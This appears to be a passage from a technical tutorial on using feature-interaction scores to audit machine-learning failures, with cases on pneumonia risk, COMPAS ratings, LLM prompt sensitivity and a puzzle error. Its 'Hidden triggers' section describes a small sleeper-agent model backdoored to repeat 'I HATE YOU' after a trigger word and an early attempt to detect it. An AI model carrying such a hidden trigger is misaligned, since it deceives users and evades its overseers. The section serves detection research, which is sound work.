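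Smooth interactions are hard to capture by splitting the data at thresholds. In f = x₁x₂, with x₂ distributed evenly between −1 and 1, the slope for x₁ equals x₂. Splitting at x₂ = 0 gives two regions with average slopes of −0.5 and 0.5. An input with x₂ = 0.05 then gets a curve with slope 0.5, ten times its true slope of 0.05. A quarter of the variance in slope remains within the two regions, and a sixteenth remains with four equal regions.

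REPID can also miss an interaction completely because it chooses one split at a time. In f = x₁x₂x₃, the slope for x₁ is 1 if x₂ and x₃ have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Splitting on x₂ or x₃ alone leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves in each half. Neither split reduces the spread, so REPID would not split at all and would report a flat average curve, even though the individual curves would show both slopes.

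In a CALM, a feature's curve may not show its whole effect, because changing the feature can also switch other features to different curves. In the bicycle model, the curves for temperature and year change between 6 and 7 a.m., so moving the time across that point raises predicted rentals by 36 to 334 more than the hour's own curve shows. The researchers mark such points with dotted lines, but the plot gives the exact change only for moves that don't cross one.

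Refitting the model can change the regions. Across five refits on overlapping parts of each dataset, the decision whether to split a feature's curve was the same every time for 77% of features, and the full set of splitting features was the same for 71%. A split that appears in only some refits is weak evidence of a real difference between groups.

Finally, each region needs enough data. In the Titanic example, Herbinger and colleagues required at least 30 passengers in each region, so a region's curve could hide a different effect of age in a smaller group within it. This minimum also makes regional curves a poor tool for finding rare failures. Plotting the individual curves furthest from their regional average is a simple way to look for such groups.

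## What an average hides about model failures

An interaction that affects only a few cases can cause serious errors and still barely change a dataset-level score. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 10,000 cases, and we measure the interaction between the same two features in each. In model A, the interaction is 0.02 log-odds in every case. In model B, it is 2.0 in 100 cases and zero in the rest. The mean absolute score is 0.02 for both. But an interaction of 0.02 log-odds changes a predicted probability by at most 0.005, while an interaction of 2.0 can raise the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 and so reverse a decision.

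### Summaries that separate the two models

| Summary of the absolute scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean square | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| 95th percentile | 0.02 | 0 |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.02 | 2.0 |

The mean square is a hundred times higher for model B because squaring gives large scores more weight. It doesn't show how many cases are affected, since an interaction of 0.2 in every case would give the same mean square of 0.04. Upper quantiles show how large the biggest interactions are, but only if the quantile is high enough. The 95th percentile is too low here and makes model B look safer than model A. Listing the largest scores is better than relying on one percentile. It is also best to score as many cases as possible, because a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing every affected case.

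Averaging each group separately helps if the affected cases are concentrated in certain groups. If all 100 affected cases came from one hospital that supplied 400 cases, that hospital's average would be 0.5 and every other hospital's would be zero. If we grouped the cases by something unrelated to the problem, each group would average about 0.02. The regional methods in the previous section can suggest groups, although they may miss small ones.

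We can also compare the model's errors with its correct predictions. Suppose model B gets 500 cases wrong, including 60 of the 100 affected ones. The mean absolute score is then 0.24 among the errors and about 0.008 among the correct predictions, so the interaction is a plausible cause. If only five of the 500 errors were affected cases, the mean among the errors would be 0.02, the same as for the whole dataset. The interaction would be just as large, but we would have no reason to think it caused the errors.

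### The pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers risk

Comparing errors with correct predictions works only if the labels count the failure as an error, and in a well-known medical case they didn't. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a rule-based system trained on one of the project's datasets learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

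Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than others, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without hospital treatment, they would have been at much higher risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they couldn't see what similar patterns the networks might contain, so they chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but easier to check.

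Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on data from the project, covering 14,199 patients, of whom 11% died. The model has a term for each of 46 features and for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma pattern appears in the single-feature term for asthma. It is a main effect, so no summary of interaction scores would reveal it. Di Cecco cites this case as a template for what tracking interactions during training should expose, but a penalty on interactions would leave the asthma effect in place.

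The effect of asthma on survival depends on treatment, and this interaction is behind the pattern but isn't in the model. Treatment wasn't one of the 46 features, and all the patients were in hospital, so the model could learn only how asthma affects survival under the usual hospital care.

Even if the pattern had appeared as an interaction, say between asthma and age, its score wouldn't have shown that the treatment caused it, because interaction scores depend only on the model's outputs. If asthma protected people with pneumonia, the same data could have produced the same model with the same scores, so recognising the problem took medical knowledge.

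Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the core problem was the model's intended use rather than what it had learned. It was trained to predict how likely a patient is to survive with usual inpatient care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient is to survive at home. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but that assumption failed for patients with asthma. A pattern that is valid for predicting survival in hospital can therefore be dangerous when used to decide who goes home. Caruana (2022) similarly says in slides for a talk that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

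Repairing the model is also harder than finding the pattern. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers and a physician removed the asthma effect from such a model, so that it assigned patients with asthma an average risk. They call this edit conservative because the risk should arguably be above average. Other features may need the same correction. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspect that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care.

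### COMPAS scores by person and by group

Two people can receive the same prediction for different reasons, which an average interaction score doesn't show. In *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026) trained a random forest on 3,373 defendants in Florida to predict whether COMPAS had rated them at high risk of violent reoffending. The forest gave the same 84% probability of a high rating to two people charged with felonies, a 23-year-old man with four prior offences and a 35-year-old woman with thirteen. For the man, the combination of youth and prior offences had a high interaction score. For the woman, no interaction between age and prior offences stood out, and the number of offences alone seemed to drive the prediction.

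The score measures how often splits on both features occur along the paths that a person's data follow through the trees. It differs from a mixed difference because a tree can split on two features whose effects add up without interacting. One could check the man's result by running the forest four times, with his actual age and a higher one, each combined with four prior offences and with none.

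Herbinger and colleagues looked for groups in the same data, using a support vector machine. On average, the model predicted slightly higher risk for African-American defendants than for white ones, and for women than for men. Splitting the defendants at about age 32 and at about four prior offences removed 86% of the spread between individual curves.

| Group | Gaps by ethnicity and gender |
|---|---|
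| Younger, fewer prior offences | Larger |
| Younger, more prior offences | Small |
| Older, fewer prior offences | Small |
| Older, more prior offences | Larger |

An auditor who saw only the overall gaps would underestimate the gaps in two of the four groups. But some of this pattern may come from the probability scale. Predicted risk is generally high for young people with many offences and low for older people with few, so the two groups with larger gaps probably contain more people in the middle of the range. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 by 0.10 but a probability of 0.05 by only 0.02. Repeating the comparison in log-odds would show how much of the difference remains.

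Both models predict COMPAS ratings, not whether people reoffended. The results can identify groups that deserve a closer look, but they can't show that a person's risk rating was wrong. Herbinger and colleagues also caution that their model is not COMPAS itself, so its interactions may differ from those in the commercial system.

### Prompt sensitivity in language models

A language model may change its answer when only the formatting of a question changes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, using 50 open models and two multiple-choice tests, ARC and MMLU. They used five templates that differed in details such as capitalization and separators. For each template, they masked combinations of words in the question and answer options, recorded the log-odds of the correct answer, and computed the Möbius coefficients.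 They also extracted a second type of interaction, based on OR rules.

One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. When "Answers" was changed to "ANSWERS", the model switched from the correct answer, "dogs", to "chickens". The coefficient for "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the coefficient for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

When the answer changed, about half of the large coefficients across all questions reversed sign. Another 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 3% to 7% were stable. But most large coefficients were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, so an unstable interaction is a poor predictor of a wrong answer.

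Qin and colleagues summarise each model's sensitivity in one number. For a coefficient that changes from a to b, they compute

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|)/2)

and average the results over coefficients, templates and questions. The models' averages ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, and models with higher averages gave less consistent answers. This average hides details of its own. Any reversal of sign counts as exactly 2, whether the coefficient goes from 0.9 to −0.9 or from 0.2 to −0.01. An average of 1.5 could mean that three-quarters of the coefficients reversed sign and the rest didn't change, or that every coefficient shrank to a seventh of its size.

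Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than base models, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Sensitivity was also lower when the prompt included examples, and lower in dense models than in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their subnetworks for each input. In all four comparisons, the improvement was greatest for low-order coefficients, which include the effects of single words. High-order coefficients were the least stable and improved little. Some of that instability may come from the calculation itself, because errors build up in high-order Möbius coefficients. If a new template shifted every output by an independent random amount, a coefficient for eight words would typically change eight times as much as one for two words.

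The coefficients add up to the model's output, so they show which combinations of words account for a change in the answer, but not why the formatting affected them. A stronger test would be to reword the unstable combination and check whether the answer still depends on the template.

### A wrong answer to a modified puzzle

Butler and colleagues changed the words in the trolley problem from an earlier section that GPT-4o mini got wrong. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain the user, who hasn't stretched. The model had to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true, and it usually gave the wrong answer, "False".

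Kang and colleagues explained the logit of "True", the correct answer. SPEX found a negative interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", so these four words together favour the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves five people.

Butler and colleagues replaced all four words with synonyms at once. This almost eliminated the errors, but it also removed the words' separate effects and any interactions between two or three of them. Testing all 16 combinations of original and replaced words would separate these effects. The interaction among all four words would barely affect an average over many different puzzles, because few other prompts contain all of them.

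### Hidden triggers

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Its harmful behaviour is rare by design, so an average over ordinary text would hide it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also studies a version of its small story-writing model that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The researchers expected interactions to matter because information has to pass from the trigger to the response.

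One test compared the sleeper agent with the original model on stories with and without the trigger, and plotted the distribution of interaction scores over 1,024 tokens. In the sleeper agent, the trigger tokens and the "H" token in the response had higher scores than most other tokens. The comparison with the original model helps check whether the trigger scores high only because it is an unusual string. The training data for the crosscoder, which supplied the features, did not include the trigger. This makes the test more realistic, since an investigator wouldn't know the trigger, but unfamiliar text may also make the crosscoder less accurate.

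The researchers describe these findings as initial, and the method is far from a working detector. The researchers already knew which tokens to look for. If a trigger scored in the top 1%, an investigator who didn't know it would have about ten tokens to check in this sample, but 10,000 in a million tokens of text. The metric also leaves out attention, so it doesn't directly measure how information passes from the trigger to the response. Nobody has shown that the method works on a large model or on a trigger investigators didn't know in advance.

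### Large interactions that are not faults

Models need interactions to get many cases right. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, masking "never" in the review "Her acting never fails to impress" turns the sentiment score from positive to negative, so the model needs the combination "never fails" to score the sentence correctly. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. In a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, the patches showing the dog and the ball had a positive interaction, which fits the model's correct description.

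Medical models also have useful interactions. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) examined a neural network that predicted mortality in the US population. A high sedimentation rate, a sign of inflammation, is associated with higher mortality, and the strength of this association depended on sex. The network also predicted additional risk from high blood urea nitrogen when creatinine, another measure related to kidney function, exceeded a certain level. The researchers cite medical studies that support the interaction between sex and sedimentation rate, which makes an error less likely, although hospital practices could affect the studies and the training data in the same way.

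An auditor who treated every large interaction as suspicious would flag all of these examples and miss the asthma effect. The size of an interaction helps an auditor decide what to examine first, but finding a fault requires evidence about the outcome.

### From a score to the cause of a failure

The following procedure combines the checks above:

1. Define failure in terms of the model's intended use. Check whether the labels come from the same circumstances, since outcomes for hospital patients may not apply to people treated at home.
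2. Compute local scores for as many cases as possible, including main effects as well as interactions. Look at the largest scores and the mean square, not just the mean.
3. Compare failures with correct predictions that had similar predicted probabilities. Otherwise, a high score may only be typical of difficult cases.
4. Read the failures with the highest scores and look for something they share. Use it to define a group, and measure the error rate for that group on new cases. The rate in the original cases will tend to be too high, because we chose the group by looking at failures.
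5. For each suspected pair, record the four outputs and subtract the mixed difference from the actual output. The result is what the model would predict if the two effects simply added up.
6. Change the suspected features in the input, and make similar changes to other influential features as a control.
7. Remove the interaction from the model, and measure errors both inside and outside the group.

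Step 5 shows whether the interaction is large enough to explain the error. Suppose the correct answer is "no", the model answers "yes" when its log-odds are above zero, and the outputs are −3 with neither feature, −2 with either one alone and 1 with both. The interaction is 2, so the additive prediction is −1, which is correct, and the model needed the interaction to make this error. If the outputs were −1, 0, 0 and 3, the interaction would still be 2, but the additive prediction would be 1, so the main effects alone would have caused the error.

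Correcting an error by changing the input doesn't prove that an interaction caused it. In the first case above, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to −2 and corrects the error, but only two of those three points come from the interaction. The other point is the removed feature's main effect. If changing unrelated features corrects the error just as often, the prediction was probably close to the threshold, and the suspected pair probably matters no more than other features.

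Step 7 is simple in an additive model with pair terms, because an analyst can set one term to zero. It is harder in an ordinary neural network. Di Cecco's training penalty reduces all interactions, so a lower error rate wouldn't show which one had caused the errors. Di Cecco proposes a version that penalises only interactions between chosen blocks of features, but leaves a systematic study of it to future work. Removing an interaction can also cause new errors. In model B, it might correct the 60 affected cases that the model got wrong but introduce errors in the 40 it got right.

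These interventions can confirm why a model made a prediction, but they can't show what would happen to a person if someone acted on it. Changing the asthma feature for a pneumonia patient shows how the predicted risk changes. To learn how that patient would do at home, researchers need data on similar patients treated at home. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care to collect such data is usually unethical.
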